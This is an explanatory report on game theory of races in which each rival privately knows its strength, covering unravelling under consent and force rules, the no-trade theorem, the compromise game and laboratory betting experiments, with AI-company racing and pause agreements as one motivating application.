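# Unravelling and Threshold Strategies in Races Where Each Side Privately Knows Its Position

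## Races, private information and threshold strategies

In a race with private information, each of two rivals knows something about its own position that the other does not, and must choose whether to compete or hold back before that information is revealed. States developing weapons, litigants about to go to trial and firms with competing research programmes all face this choice. Game theorists ask which rules each side would still follow once it has worked out what the other will do. In several of these games, moderate rules fail this test because the best reply to a moderate rule is a more extreme one, and the best reply to that is more extreme still. This "unravelling" can continue until nobody competes or everybody does.

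Heads of AI companies have described their own position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would back a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the paper's model, two firms each advance a technology until they choose to stop for good. The further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low relative to the profit from advancing, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too, so it needs to predict what the rival will do.

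### What each side knows

That prediction depends on what the rivals know. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology, and compares three levels of information about research capability. With public information, both states know both capabilities. With private information, each knows only its own. With unknown information, neither knows even its own, so a government cannot tell whether its money and laboratories contribute to progress. The paper treats this last case as a lower bound, since real states usually have some idea of how they are doing.

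Emery-Xu and colleagues regard private information as the more realistic case for races of this kind. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme in "closed cities" that most maps left out. But states sometimes want rivals to know what they can do, and the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 made their capabilities public. Boasts are less reliable evidence than tests. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately put the Soviet Union far ahead. By 1961, when Washington learned of its mistake, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. The Americans had always known their own number but had been wrong about the relative lead, meaning how far one side is ahead of the other.

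A single race can mix public and private information. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point to the gap between AI firms' deployed capabilities, which anyone can inspect, and their internal ones, which are often private. In one version of their model, each firm sees its rival's internal progress only after a fixed lag.

Game theorists call whatever a player privately knows about itself its type, which might be its military strength, its progress on a project or its cost of arming. Each side also needs beliefs about the other's type. Models usually assume a common prior, meaning that both sides start from the same probabilities and come to differ only because each then receives private information. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) defends this assumption for international crises, arguing that differences in belief come from things like confidential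 intelligence and personal background. It contrasts private information with common knowledge, which both sides know, know that the other knows, and so on without end. For example, it was common knowledge in the Second World War that Britain is an island, but the quality of a country's troops might not be common knowledge.

One small game, which Carrillo and Palfrey (2008) used in laboratory experiments in *The Compromise Game*, is enough to explain most of the theory. Each side's strength is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and the two numbers independent. Each side sees only its own number. If they fight, the side with the higher number gets 1 and the other gets 0. If they do not fight, there is a truce and each side gets a fixed payoff M between 0 and 1. Carrillo and Palfrey tried M = 0.5, where a truce and a fight give the same total payoff, and M = 0.39,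 where a truce wastes part of the prize. If M were above 0.5, fighting would be the wasteful option, which is the normal assumption about wars.

A side with strength 0.6 beats 60% of the rivals it might meet. On average it is ahead by 0.1, but its true relative lead could be anything from 0.4 behind to 0.6 ahead (own working). Its type is therefore a noisy signal of the lead, even though it knows its own strength exactly. The example also assumes a fully decisive contest, in which the slightest advantage in strength guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues let decisiveness vary, down to contests where the outcome is a matter of luck.

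### Who can start the contest

The example leaves open how a fight comes about, which matters a great deal. Under a consent rule, the contest takes place only if both sides choose it, as with a bet. In an example from Fey and Ramsay's 2007 paper, Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. If both agree to play, the higher number gains one unit, the lower number loses one, and each player pays a small fee. If either declines, no money changes hands. Suppose Alice has rolled a 4 and hasn't yet considered which numbers would lead Bob to agree. She beats three of his possible numbers and loses to two, so she expects to gain a sixth of a unit before the fee, and the bet looks worth taking.

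Under a force rule, the contest takes place if either side chooses it, as in a lawsuit. Carrillo and Palfrey describe a plaintiff and a defendant who each have private information about the strength of their case and the leanings of the jury. Both must agree to settle, but either can insist on a trial. They contrast such disputes with bets, where the risky outcome requires agreement instead of the safe one.

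Researchers have modelled war under both rules. Fey and Ramsay's 2007 paper applies the consent rule, assuming that a country can always fall back on a settlement procedure. They say they adopt this assumption to isolate one explanation of war, not because it fits every crisis. Their later work applies the force rule. A technology race looks closer to the lawsuit, since either side can break a pause, and Carrillo and Palfrey list a research race between two firms among their cases. The force rule still fits imperfectly, because in its pure form a side that held back fights at full strength if a contest happens anyway, whereas a laboratory that paused while its rival pressed on would have lost ground.

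In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009), each player acts as a hawk or a dove. Each privately knows its type, which is its gain or loss from acting as a hawk. If the other player is a hawk, a hawk also loses an amount c, while a dove loses d. Attacking alone, clashing and being caught off guard therefore have different payoffs. "Mutual-threat game" is a convenient name for games in which each side has private information and chooses between holding back and an act that puts the other at risk.

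### Asking when a choice matters

A strategy in any of these games assigns an action to every type a side might be. Even a side that knows it is strong needs a strategy that covers being weak, because its rival cannot see its type and must respond to the whole strategy. A best reply is a strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other side. The two sides are in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, when each side's strategy is a best reply to the other's, so that no type on either side would gain by switching actions.

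To find its best reply, a side should consider only the opponent types against which its decision affects the outcome. This step is easy to miss, and the rest of the theory depends on it. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, explain it for the force rule. If the opponent fights, there will be a war whatever the side does, so it should compare fighting with a truce as though it already knew the opponent to be one of the types that hold back. Under the consent rule, a decision to fight has an effect only if the opponent has also chosen to fight, so the side should consider only the types that would fight.

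In the running example, suppose a side with strength 0.6 faces a rival that chooses to fight whenever its own strength is above 0.5. Ignoring the rival's choice, the side has a 60% chance of winning, but the relevant chance depends on the rule for starting the contest. Under the force rule, the side's choice matters only against rivals below 0.5. It beats all of them, so the relevant chance is 100%. Under the consent rule, its choice matters only against rivals between 0.5 and 1. One in five of these is weaker than 0.6, so the relevant chance is 20% (own working).

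This reasoning applies even when a player observes nothing. If the sides move in turn, the second mover sees the first one hold back, but if they move at the same time, each has to reason as if it had seen the other hold back. Fey and Ramsay compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. A company that wins the bidding for an oil field learns from winning that the other bidders thought the field was worth less than it did, and it should have allowed for that before bidding.

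An example from the same paper shows how much difference this step can make. Two countries can each be one of three equally likely types: A has poison gas and the means to deliver it, B has gas masks but no gas, and C has neither. Type A wins 90% of the time against C but only 30% against B. Type B wins 70% against A and 50% against C. Two countries of the same type are evenly matched. Averaged over all possible opponents, A and B have the same chance of winning, 17 in 30. Suppose the opponent fights only if it is type A, under the force rule. A country's own choice then matters only against B and C, against which A wins 60% of the time on average and B wins 50%. If a peaceful settlement gives each side half the prize and war has a small cost, A should fight and B should settle, despite their equal average odds.

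None of this would arise if each side's only private information were its own cost of fighting. An opponent's costs have no effect on who wins, so a country would care how likely its opponent was to fight, but not which types of opponent fought. The inference matters when something each side privately knows about itself, such as its strength, affects the other side's payoff.

### Why best replies are usually thresholds

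In the running example, the best reply to any rival plan is a threshold strategy, in which a player fights when their strength is above some cut-off and holds back when it is below. The rival's plan determines which rival types the player's choice matters against, and this group is the same whatever the player's own strength. A stronger player beats at least as many types in the group as a weaker one does, while a truce gives both the same payoff, M. The gain from fighting therefore never falls as strength rises, so it can change from negative to positive at most once. Every type fights if the cut-off is 0, and none does if it is 1.

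Threshold strategies require types that can be ranked on a single scale. The gas-and-masks example has no such ranking, since B has an advantage over A and A over C, yet B has none over C. Threshold strategies can also fail when the two sides' types are highly correlated. Baliga and Sjöström consider cut-off strategies very natural because they fit the intuition that a more hostile player is more likely to be aggressive, but they describe this exception. A very hostile player then expects a very hostile opponent and hence a clash. If a clash is far worse than being caught off guard, that player may hold back where a milder one would attack. This cannot happen when strengths are independent, as in the running example.

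### The best-reply curve

When both sides use thresholds, a single curve can describe the game. The horizontal axis shows the rival's cut-off t, from 0 to 1, and the curve's height at each t is the cut-off that does best against it. On the 45-degree line, the two cut-offs are equal. If the players are in identical positions, a shared cut-off is an equilibrium exactly where the curve meets this line, because each player's cut-off is then the best reply to the other's.

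On this graph, unravelling occurs when the curve stays on one side of the line and meets it only at an end. From any cut-off in between, repeatedly replacing the cut-off with the best reply to it moves it in the same direction until it reaches 0 or 1. Two careful players could reason through these steps before either had acted. Four curves invented for this report, none of them from a particular game, show the possibilities.

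| Best reply to cut-off t | Position against the 45-degree line | When t goes up, the reply | Repeated replies, starting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9t | below it, meeting at 0 | goes up | 0.45, 0.405, 0.365, down towards 0 |
| 0.1 + 0.9t | above it, meeting at 1 | goes up | 0.55, 0.595, 0.636, up towards 1 |
| 0.2 + 0.5t | crosses at 0.4 | goes up | 0.45, 0.425, 0.413, towards 0.4 |
| 1 − 0.5t | crosses at two thirds | goes down | 0.75, 0.625, 0.688, towards two thirds |

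Under the force rule, if the rival fights whatever its type, a side's own choice has no effect, so every plan is a best reply, including fighting. Universal fighting is therefore always an equilibrium under the force rule, though trivially so, and universal refusal is always an equilibrium under the consent rule for the same reason. The remaining question in each game is whether a more moderate equilibrium also exists.

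The table also separates two meanings of the claim that best replies "rise". The reply can be higher than the cut-off it responds to, as when a player facing a rival with a cut-off of 0.5 does best with something higher, or it can increase as the rival's cut-off increases. The first curve rises only in the second sense, and it unravels downwards. Actions are strategic complements when each side becomes more inclined to act aggressively as the other becomes more likely to do so, and strategic substitutes when each becomes less inclined. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, they are complements if being caught off guard is worse than a clash (d above c) and substitutes if it is less bad. The best-reply curve slopes up for complements and down for substitutes.

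Slope alone does not determine whether a game unravels. A continuous curve that slopes down throughout must cross the line between the ends, so a shared moderate cut-off always exists. If the curve is steep, though, repeated replies can move away from that cut-off, towards one side attacking and the other backing down. An upward-sloping curve may or may not cross the line. Baliga and Sjöström's conditions for a single equilibrium keep the slope below one in absolute value, so when one player changes its cut-off, its rival responds with a smaller change. The first three curves in the table all meet that condition, but two of them have their only equilibrium at an extreme.

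## When both sides must insist, thresholds rise until nobody fights

Under the consent rule, a contest happens only if both sides insist on one. In the running example, this makes every moderate cut-off too low. Suppose the rival insists only when its strength is above t. A side's choice then matters only against rivals with strengths between t and 1. If its own strength s is below t, it loses to all of them. If s is above t, it beats those with strengths between t and s, a fraction (s − t)/(1 − t) of the group. Declining gives the truce payoff M for certain, so insisting is better only if (s − t)/(1 − t) is greater than M, that is, if s is greater than t + M(1 − t).

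The best reply to t is therefore t + M(1 − t), which is above t whenever M is positive and t is below 1. Each round of replies removes a share M of the types that were still insisting. With M = 0.5 and a rival that starts by always insisting, the cut-off rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and on towards 1 (own working). No cut-off below 1 is a best reply to itself, so in equilibrium the two sides never fight.

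The weakest type that still insists is weaker than anyone it could end up fighting, so it is sure to lose and should take M instead. Once it drops out, a slightly stronger type is in the same position.

A smaller M slows this down but doesn't stop it. A side with strength 0.9 gives up at the fourth round of replies if M is 0.5, but only at the twenty-second if M is 0.1 (own working). When M is 0.1, both sides would commit to fighting before they learned their strengths, since a contest is worth 0.5 to each on average and a truce only 0.1. But a side that then learned its strength was low would want to back out.

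Alice and Bob's dice game ends the same way. Alice rolled a 4 and thought her chances were good because she took all of Bob's numbers to be equally likely. Fey and Ramsay point out that if Bob reasons as she did, he agrees to play only on a 4, 5 or 6, so her 4 can at best tie. They then rule out 5, and finally 6, since two sixes tie and both players still pay the fee. Exact best replies lead to this result in fewer steps. If Bob plays on 4, 5 or 6, a 5 is equally likely to win, tie or lose, so the fee already makes it a bad bet (own working).

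### The no-trade theorem

The general result comes from the economics of trade. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) ask whether a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop should use it to speculate in futures. They conclude that he will find nobody to speculate with. They assume that the traders have already made every exchange that could benefit them all, so the only remaining motive for a trade is the hope of an advantageous bet. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to accept it, everyone must be indifferent between trading and not trading. If all the traders are strictly averse to risk, no trade takes place.

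The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a trade were commonly known to be acceptable in some set of circumstances E, and at least one trader strictly gained from it. Then no trader would expect to lose, whatever they had privately learned within E. So before anyone had private information, the traders could have agreed to carry out the trade whenever E occurred. Averaged over everything they might learn, this agreement would leave nobody worse off and somebody better off. But this contradicts the assumption that they had already used up all such opportunities.

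The contradiction is more direct for a bet between two people. If each expects to gain no matter what they have privately learned within E, then each must gain on average over E. But one bettor's gain is the other's loss, so the two averages must sum to zero. *Don't Bet on It* (Sebenius and Geanakoplos, 1983) is an early treatment of such bets, and Fey and Ramsay list it with Milgrom and Stokey's paper among the sources of the no-trade result.

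Common knowledge is a demanding condition, and an example from Milgrom and Stokey shows how much depends on it. Two players consider a one-dollar bet whose odds depend on which of five states has occurred. Each player has only partial information about the state.

| State | Probability of the state | Player 1's chance of winning | Player 1 learns | Player 2 learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
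| 2 | 0.20 | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the state is 3. Player 1 knows that it is 3 or 4 and puts their own chance of winning at two thirds. Player 2 knows that it is 2 or 3 and also puts their own chance at two thirds. If both players are naive, they accept the bet.

A slightly more careful Player 1 considers what Player 2's acceptance would reveal. In state 3, Player 2 would accept for the reason just given. In state 4, Player 2 would know only that the state was 4 or 5, would expect a five-ninths chance of winning, and would also accept. Player 2's acceptance therefore gives Player 1 no new information, and the bet still looks good.

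But the reasoning can go further. In state 5, Player 1 knows the state and refuses. So when Player 2 has learned "4 or 5", a bet can go ahead only in state 4, where Player 2 has a 25% chance of winning, and Player 2 should refuse too. Player 1, having learned "3 or 4", can then get a bet only in state 3, where the odds are even. Player 2 can reason the same way from state 1, so both decline if they dislike risk even slightly.

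In state 3, each naive player knows that the other is willing to bet. But Player 1 doesn't know whether Player 2 knows that Player 1 is willing, because the state might be 4, and Player 2 would then have to allow for state 5, in which Player 1 refuses. This gap in what Player 1 knows about Player 2's knowledge is enough to let the naive bet go through.

Each further round of replies in the running example needs another such level. With M = 0.5, a side with strength 0.99 gives up only at the seventh round. But when strengths are random, a few rounds are enough to prevent most fights. The two sides fight in 25% of pairings if both stop at a cut-off of 0.5, and in fewer than 2% if both stop at 0.875 (own working).

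Milgrom and Stokey's theorem requires only what they call concordant beliefs, a weaker condition than a common prior. The traders must agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if a given fact were true, but they may disagree about how likely the fact was to begin with. The weaker condition helps less outside a market. Two traders who start from different odds have a reason to bet before any private information arrives, and the theorem assumes that they have already done so. Rival states or laboratories have usually had no chance to make such bets, so for them a common prior is the natural way to meet the theorem's conditions.

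The running example unravels even without the assumption that nobody gains from the contest itself. With M = 0.39, the two sides together get more from a contest than from a truce. This is plausible in Carrillo and Palfrey's example of a research race, where the winner becomes a monopolist and typically earns more than two firms sharing the market would earn together. The cut-off still rises to 1 because the contest is fully decisive and the weakest type that insists always loses.

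The result can change when luck affects who wins. Suppose a side's chance of winning is one half plus half the difference between its strength and its rival's, so that a side with strength 0.6 beats one with strength 0.8 in 40% of contests. If the rival insists only above t, its average strength when it insists is (1 + t)/2. When a truce is worth M = 0.5, the best reply is again halfway between t and 1, and nobody fights. When M = 0.39, the best reply is 0.28 + 0.5t, and the cut-off stops rising at 0.56, where the weakest insister wins exactly 39% of its contests. Two sides using that cut-off fight in about 19% of pairings (own working). When luck matters, then, a joint gain from competing can keep some types insisting, and they all stop only if a truce is worth at least as much as the average contest.

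### When insisting wins a concession

Turning down a bet leaves both people where they were, but a government that gives way to an ultimatum usually gives something up to the other government. Fey and Ramsay rule this out by assuming that the terms of a settlement can depend on what each side privately knows but not on which side stood firm. They show what happens without this assumption in a game where neither side has any private information. If both negotiate, each gets half the prize. If one negotiates and the other stands firm, the firm side gets everything. If both stand firm, each gets half minus a cost smaller than one half. Standing firm is better whatever the other side does, so there is always a war.

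We can make the same change to the running example. If both sides insist, they fight, and the stronger one gets 1 while the weaker one gets 0. If both yield, each gets M. If only one insists, it gets V and the other gets Y, with V above M and M above Y. Suppose the rival insists when its strength is above t, so it yields with probability t. A side weaker than t would lose any fight, so insisting is a pure bluff. Compared with yielding, the bluff gains V − M if the rival yields and loses Y if the rival insists. It breaks even when t(V − M) = (1 − t)Y, which gives a cut-off of t = Y/(V − M + Y).

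With V = 0.8, M = 0.5 and Y = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.4. If the rival's cut-off t is below 0.4, the best reply is 0.2 + 0.5t. Starting from a rival that always insists (t = 0), successive best replies are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, rising towards 0.4 but never passing it. If the rival's cut-off is above 0.4, the rival yields so often that even the weakest side should insist, so the best reply drops to 0. When both sides use a cut-off of 0.4, they fight in 36% of pairings, one gives way to the other in 48%, and they have a truce in 16% (own working).

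The formula also gives both extreme results. If insisting wins no concession (V = M), the cut-off is 1 and nobody fights. If the side that yields gets nothing (Y = 0), the cut-off is 0 and everybody fights, much as in Fey and Ramsay's example. Between these extremes, a larger concession makes more types insist.

The cut-off of 0.4 is somewhat fragile because a side below it gets 0.32 on average whether it insists or yields, so it has no positive reason to yield. This indifference arises because the stronger side always wins the contest. Sides with strengths 0.1 and 0.3 both lose to every rival above 0.4, so they face the same choice. If luck also affects the outcome, the side at 0.1 is less likely to win than the side at 0.3, but both still get the same payoff from yielding. Only a side exactly at the cut-off is then indifferent, and every weaker side strictly prefers to yield.

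Luck can also move the cut-off a long way. Suppose the chance of winning is one half plus half the difference in strength, with V = 0.8, M = 0.5 and Y = 0.2 as before. If the rival always insists, even the weakest possible side wins a quarter of the time, which is better than the 0.2 it gets by yielding. Every type should insist, whatever cut-off the rival uses. With a smaller concession, V = 0.6 and Y = 0.4, there is a moderate cut-off at about 0.37, and all types below it strictly prefer to yield (own working).

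### Betting games in the laboratory

Several experiments have tested whether people actually follow this chain of reasoning, using bets that should never take place. Sonsino, Erev and Gilat ran an early one. As Carrillo and Palfrey describe it, there are four possible states, and a bet goes ahead only if both players agree. Players generally know only roughly which state has occurred, but in two of the states one player knows exactly. That player's refusal starts the unravelling, as in states 1 and 5 of Milgrom and Stokey's example. Carrillo and Palfrey expected this simple structure to make learning easier.

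It doesn't seem to have helped much. *Imperfect Choice or Imperfect Attention?* (Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues, 2014) reviews this experiment and two later ones, and concludes that all three found substantial betting where theory predicts none, with surprisingly little learning over many trials. One of the later studies, *Strength of dominance and depths of reasoning* (Søvik, 2009), compared two slightly different versions of the game. Very similar reasoning leads to no betting in both, but only one can be solved by repeatedly discarding choices that are worse whatever the other player does. The usual game can't be solved this way, because a hopeless bet loses nothing if the other player declines, so it is never better than refusing but isn't always worse. Søvik found that this difference between the versions did affect how people played.

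Because the right answer in these designs is always to refuse, every mistake counts as too much betting, and subjects may well doubt that anyone would pay them just to refuse 40 times. Brocas and colleagues therefore used games in which the equilibrium choice is sometimes to bet and sometimes to refuse. The state is A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns whether it is C, and Player 2 learns whether it is A. Each player gets a known sum unless both bet.

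In one of the games, the known sum is 10 and Player 2 would get 0 from a bet in state A, so a Player 2 who learns that the state is A should refuse. A Player 1 who knows only that the state is A or B must infer this refusal to see that a bet can take effect only in B, where Player 1 would get less than 10. A Player 2 who knows only that the state is B or C must then predict what that Player 1 will do. This prediction depends on Player 2's own payoff in A, even though Player 2 already knows that the state is not A.

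In the main sessions, 58 subjects at Caltech and UCLA each played 40 rounds with changing partners. After every round, they learned the true state and the other player's choice. The table below shows how often they made the equilibrium choice. Its last two rows leave out cases in which averaging one's own payoffs happens to give the right answer.

| What the player has to work out | Caltech | UCLA |
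|---|---|---|
| Only which of two known payoffs is larger | 99% | 96% |
| What a fully informed rival will do | 63% | 48% |
| What a partly informed rival will do | 27% | 22% |

Tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time, so people were systematically wrong in the hardest cases. They were about as likely to refuse a good bet as to accept a bad one, which is evidence against the idea that people in these experiments simply enjoy betting. Overall betting rates were close to those that Sonsino, Erev and Gilat had found. Play was a little closer to equilibrium in the last 20 rounds than in the first 20. A separate group of 20 subjects played for five times the money, earning about $100 each, and made similar choices.

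Brocas and colleagues hid the payoffs in on-screen boxes that subjects opened with a mouse, which showed the researchers what each person had looked at. In the cases that took one step of reasoning, Caltech subjects who opened all the necessary boxes made the equilibrium choice 71% of the time, against 15% for those who didn't. In the cases that took two steps, the figures were 33% and 15%. Inattention was thus a large part of the problem, but most subjects who had looked at everything they needed still failed to take the second step.

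Other explanations have had mixed success. Unusual attitudes to risk can't explain all the betting that theory rules out. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2009), in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, replaced the safe alternative with a gamble and still found plenty of such betting, according to Brocas and colleagues. Rogers and colleagues also found signs that people choose with some randomness and make mistakes less often when they stand to lose more. Shallow reasoning may not fully explain the betting either. In *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting*, Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues (2015) report a high rate of betting when the two players lose money overall, even where a player who disliked losses and took only one step of reasoning would refuse.

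Brocas and colleagues also found that the subjects who usually looked at the right payoffs and made the equilibrium choice, about 12% of the total, did not earn the most. They earned more than the least attentive group, but in the two-step cases they overestimated their opponents and missed chances to profit from the opponents' mistakes. A side in the running example can make the same error. Against a rival who insists on anything above 0.5, a side with strength 0.9 wins 80% of its contests, which is much better than a truce worth 0.5 (own working). A side that had followed the argument to a cut-off of 1 would refuse those contests.

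## When either side can force the race, truces unravel

Under the force rule, a side's choice matters only if its rival would accept a truce, and the rivals that accept tend to be weak. In the running example, suppose the rival accepts when its strength is below t. A side with strength t or more beats every rival that accepts. A side with a lower strength s beats a fraction s/t of them, so it should fight if s/t > M, or equivalently if s > Mt.

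The best reply to t is therefore Mt, which is always lower than t. If the rival starts by always holding back, successive replies lower the cut-off from 1 to 0.5 and then 0.25 when M = 0.5, and from 1 to 0.39 and then 0.15 when M = 0.39. Each round multiplies the share of types willing to accept a truce by M. A truce holds in about 6% of pairings when both sides use a cut-off of 0.25, and in about 2% when both use 0.15 (own working).

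A high truce payoff delays the unravelling but doesn't stop it. If each side gets M = 0.9 from a truce, the two get 1.8 in total, compared with only 1 from a fight. A side with strength 0.5 still fights from the seventh round of replies onwards (own working).

Carrillo and Palfrey call this the compromise game. Besides wars, lawsuits and research races, they apply it to election campaigns, where either candidate can draw the other into a public debate. If both sides' strengths were public, the stronger side would always fight. Carrillo and Palfrey prove that, if both sides reason correctly, private information can't lead them into agreements that one of them will later regret, even though a side that is unsure of winning has some reason to settle.

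### Why the strongest side that accepts should fight

Beyond the running example, their proof also holds when the payoffs from winning, losing and a truce vary with the two strengths, as long as each side always prefers winning to a truce and a truce to losing. The strengths can come from different distributions and can be correlated.

Suppose that in some equilibrium each side has types that accept a truce. Let A be the strongest accepting type on side 1, and B the strongest on side 2. If B were at least as strong as A, it would beat every rival that accepts, leaving aside exact ties. B's choice matters only against those rivals, so B should fight, which contradicts the assumption that it accepts. B must therefore be weaker than A. By the same reasoning, A must be weaker than B. These can't both be true, so the two sides never reach a truce in any equilibrium.

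The argument works whether the sides move at the same time or in turn, since a side's choice matters against the same rivals either way. One small exception is that when strengths are whole numbers and M = 0.5, the weakest type can also hold back, because the only rival it could reach a truce with is its equal, and it would win half of those fights anyway.

Risk aversion doesn't change the outcome, because the strongest type that accepts a truce would run no risk by fighting, since it is certain to beat every rival that its choice affects. But risk aversion does increase the number of steps. If each side values a payoff at its square root, a truce worth 0.5 counts for 0.71 and the cut-off falls from 1 to 0.71, 0.5 and 0.35. Making defeat much worse also adds steps. If the loser gets −10 instead of 0, the best reply to a cut-off of t is about 0.95t, and a side with strength 0.5 doesn't fight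 until the fifteenth round (own working). Carrillo and Palfrey stress that war is still the only equilibrium when victory is barely better than peace and defeat is a catastrophe. But a leader who doubted that the other side would follow fifteen steps of reasoning would have good reason to hold back.

The result also holds when the two sides' strengths are correlated. Suppose two laboratories draw on the same published research, so that a strong one usually has a strong rival. A strong laboratory is then less likely to win, before it considers what its rival will do. But correlation changes only how likely each type of rival is, and the strongest type that accepts a truce would beat every rival that accepts one, whatever their probabilities.

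### When luck and the cost of racing preserve a truce

The proof relies on the stronger side being certain to win and better off for winning. Carrillo and Palfrey's example of a research race doesn't quite fit their formal model, because each firm's chance of winning is proportional to the quality of its research department, so a better department can lose.

Suppose luck matters as it does in the consent-rule example, so a side's chance of winning is one half plus half the difference in strength. A truce is worth 1/2 to each side, and racing reduces each side's payoff by k. If the rival holds back when its strength is below t, a side's choice matters only against rivals in that range, whose average strength is t/2. A side with strength s beats them with probability 1/2 + (s − t/2)/2. Racing is better than a truce if this probability minus k exceeds 1/2, which simplifies to s > t/2 + 2k.

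If racing is free, the cut-off halves in each round and truces still disappear. If racing costs k = 0.1, the best-reply cut-off falls from 1 to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475, and settles at 0.4. A side with strength 0.4 has a 60% chance of beating the rivals that would hold back, and the ten points above even odds exactly offset the cost of racing. When both sides use this cut-off, 16% of pairings end in a truce. In general, the cut-off settles at 4k, so every type holds back if the cost is 0.25 or more (own working).

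As in Carrillo and Palfrey's proof, the strongest accepting type still expects to be ahead of the rivals that accept. But when luck matters, a small lead gives only a small advantage, and the lead shrinks as fewer types accept, until the advantage is no longer worth the cost of racing. If the stronger side always wins, even the slightest lead secures the whole prize. The best reply to a threshold t is then (1/2 + k)t, where k is the cost, so repeated best replies shrink the threshold to 0 for any cost below one half (own working). Luck and cost together can therefore preserve some truces, but neither can do so alone unless racing costs so much that even a certain winner would prefer a truce.

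Decisiveness therefore matters as much as cost. Halving the effect of strength on the odds doubles the cut-off. With k = 0.1, the cut-off rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the share of pairings that end in a truce rises from 16% to 64% (own working).

Universal racing is always an equilibrium under the force rule, but luck and cost make it fragile here. With k = 0.1 and luck as in the first example, if a few of the rival's types begin to hold back, every side weaker than about 0.2 does better by holding back too. Further replies raise the cut-off to 0.3, then 0.35, and on towards 0.4. In the fully decisive game, if a few types hold back, further replies bring the cut-off back down to 0 (own working).

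A shared danger works much like a cost. Suppose the race ruins both sides with probability p, leaving each with 0. The best reply to t becomes t/2 + p/(1 − p), and the cut-off settles at 2p/(1 − p), capped at 1. The table compares this with a race that the stronger side is certain to win unless both are ruined (own working).

| Drawback of racing | Cut-off if the stronger side always wins | Cut-off if luck matters | Truces if luck matters |
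|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | None |
| Each side pays 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 16% of pairings |
| Each side pays 0.25 | 0 | 1 | All |
| 10% chance of ruin | 0 | 0.22 | 5% of pairings |
| 20% chance of ruin | 0 | 0.5 | 25% of pairings |
| 33⅓% chance of ruin | 0 | 1 | All |

When the stronger side always wins, truces unravel completely at any danger below 50%. At 40%, for example, everyone races, even though a race is worth 0.6 to the two sides together and a truce is worth 1. When luck also affects who wins, no one would race at 40%.

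These figures treat ruin as no worse than losing. If ruin is instead worth −1, the cut-off at a 10% danger rises from 0.22 to 0.67 when luck matters, and a danger of one in seven is enough to make every type hold back (own working). The examples also keep the danger fixed, whereas in models of safety in races, each side can accept more danger to go faster.

### The compromise game in the laboratory

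Carrillo and Palfrey tested a version of the game in which the stronger side always won a fight and fighting itself carried no penalty. They recruited 56 Princeton students for five sessions. In each of 40 rounds, the computer paired the students at random and gave each a strength between 1 and 100. Students chose to fight or retreat knowing only their own strength, and learned their opponent's afterwards. They played 20 rounds in which both chose at once and 20 in which one chose before the other. A truce was worth 0.5 to half of the students and 0.39 to the rest.

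Both values favour the theory's prediction that everyone fights, because a truce never increases a pair's total earnings. At 0.39, a pair of students who always retreated would lose 22% of their possible joint earnings. Wanting to be fair or avoid waste therefore gave students no reason to retreat, especially over many rounds with random strengths and changing opponents.

The table gives the main results from the 2008 working paper. The last column shows the cut-off that would have earned the most against the way people actually played.

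| Order of moves | Value of a truce | Chose to fight | Median cut-off | Most profitable cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 0.39 | 66% | 37.5 | 17 |
| Both at once | 0.50 | 57% | 45.5 | 26 |
| Moving first | 0.39 | 59% | 42.5 | 15 |
| Moving first | 0.50 | 54% | 42 | 18 |
| Moving second | 0.39 | 64% | 36 | 18 |
| Moving second | 0.50 | 57% | 38 | 26 |

Both players retreated in nearly a quarter of the pairings in some sessions, although in theory the rate of fighting should have been 100% throughout. Carrillo and Palfrey report the same pattern in the abstract of their 2009 article. Players often compromised, they fought more when a truce was worth less, and first movers fought less than second movers.

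More than 97% of the students' choices were consistent with a threshold strategy. They almost never fought with a strength below 20, and they almost always fought above 60 when a truce was worth 0.39, or above 70 when it was worth 0.5. But they usually set the threshold too high. About 73% of the estimated thresholds were at least 5 points above the most profitable one, and only 7% were at least 5 points below it.

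When both players chose at once, the most profitable cut-offs were 26 in one group and 17 in the other. A single step of reasoning, choosing the best reply to the median cut-off, would have given slightly lower values of about 23 (0.5 × 45.5) and 15 (0.39 × 37.5). Fighting at every strength, as the equilibrium requires, would also have been a mistake. A player with a strength of 10 would have beaten only 22% of opponents who held back at strengths below 45.5, while a truce was worth 50% of the prize (own working).

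Carrillo and Palfrey found no consistent sign that experience pushes cut-offs down, even though players who undercut their opponents earn more. They compared the first ten rounds of each version with the last ten, which gives six comparisons. Fighting became more common in four and less common in two. The largest rise was from 48% to 66%, among second movers whose truce was worth 0.5. But in the same sessions, the rate for the largest group, players who chose simultaneously, fell from 58% to 56%.

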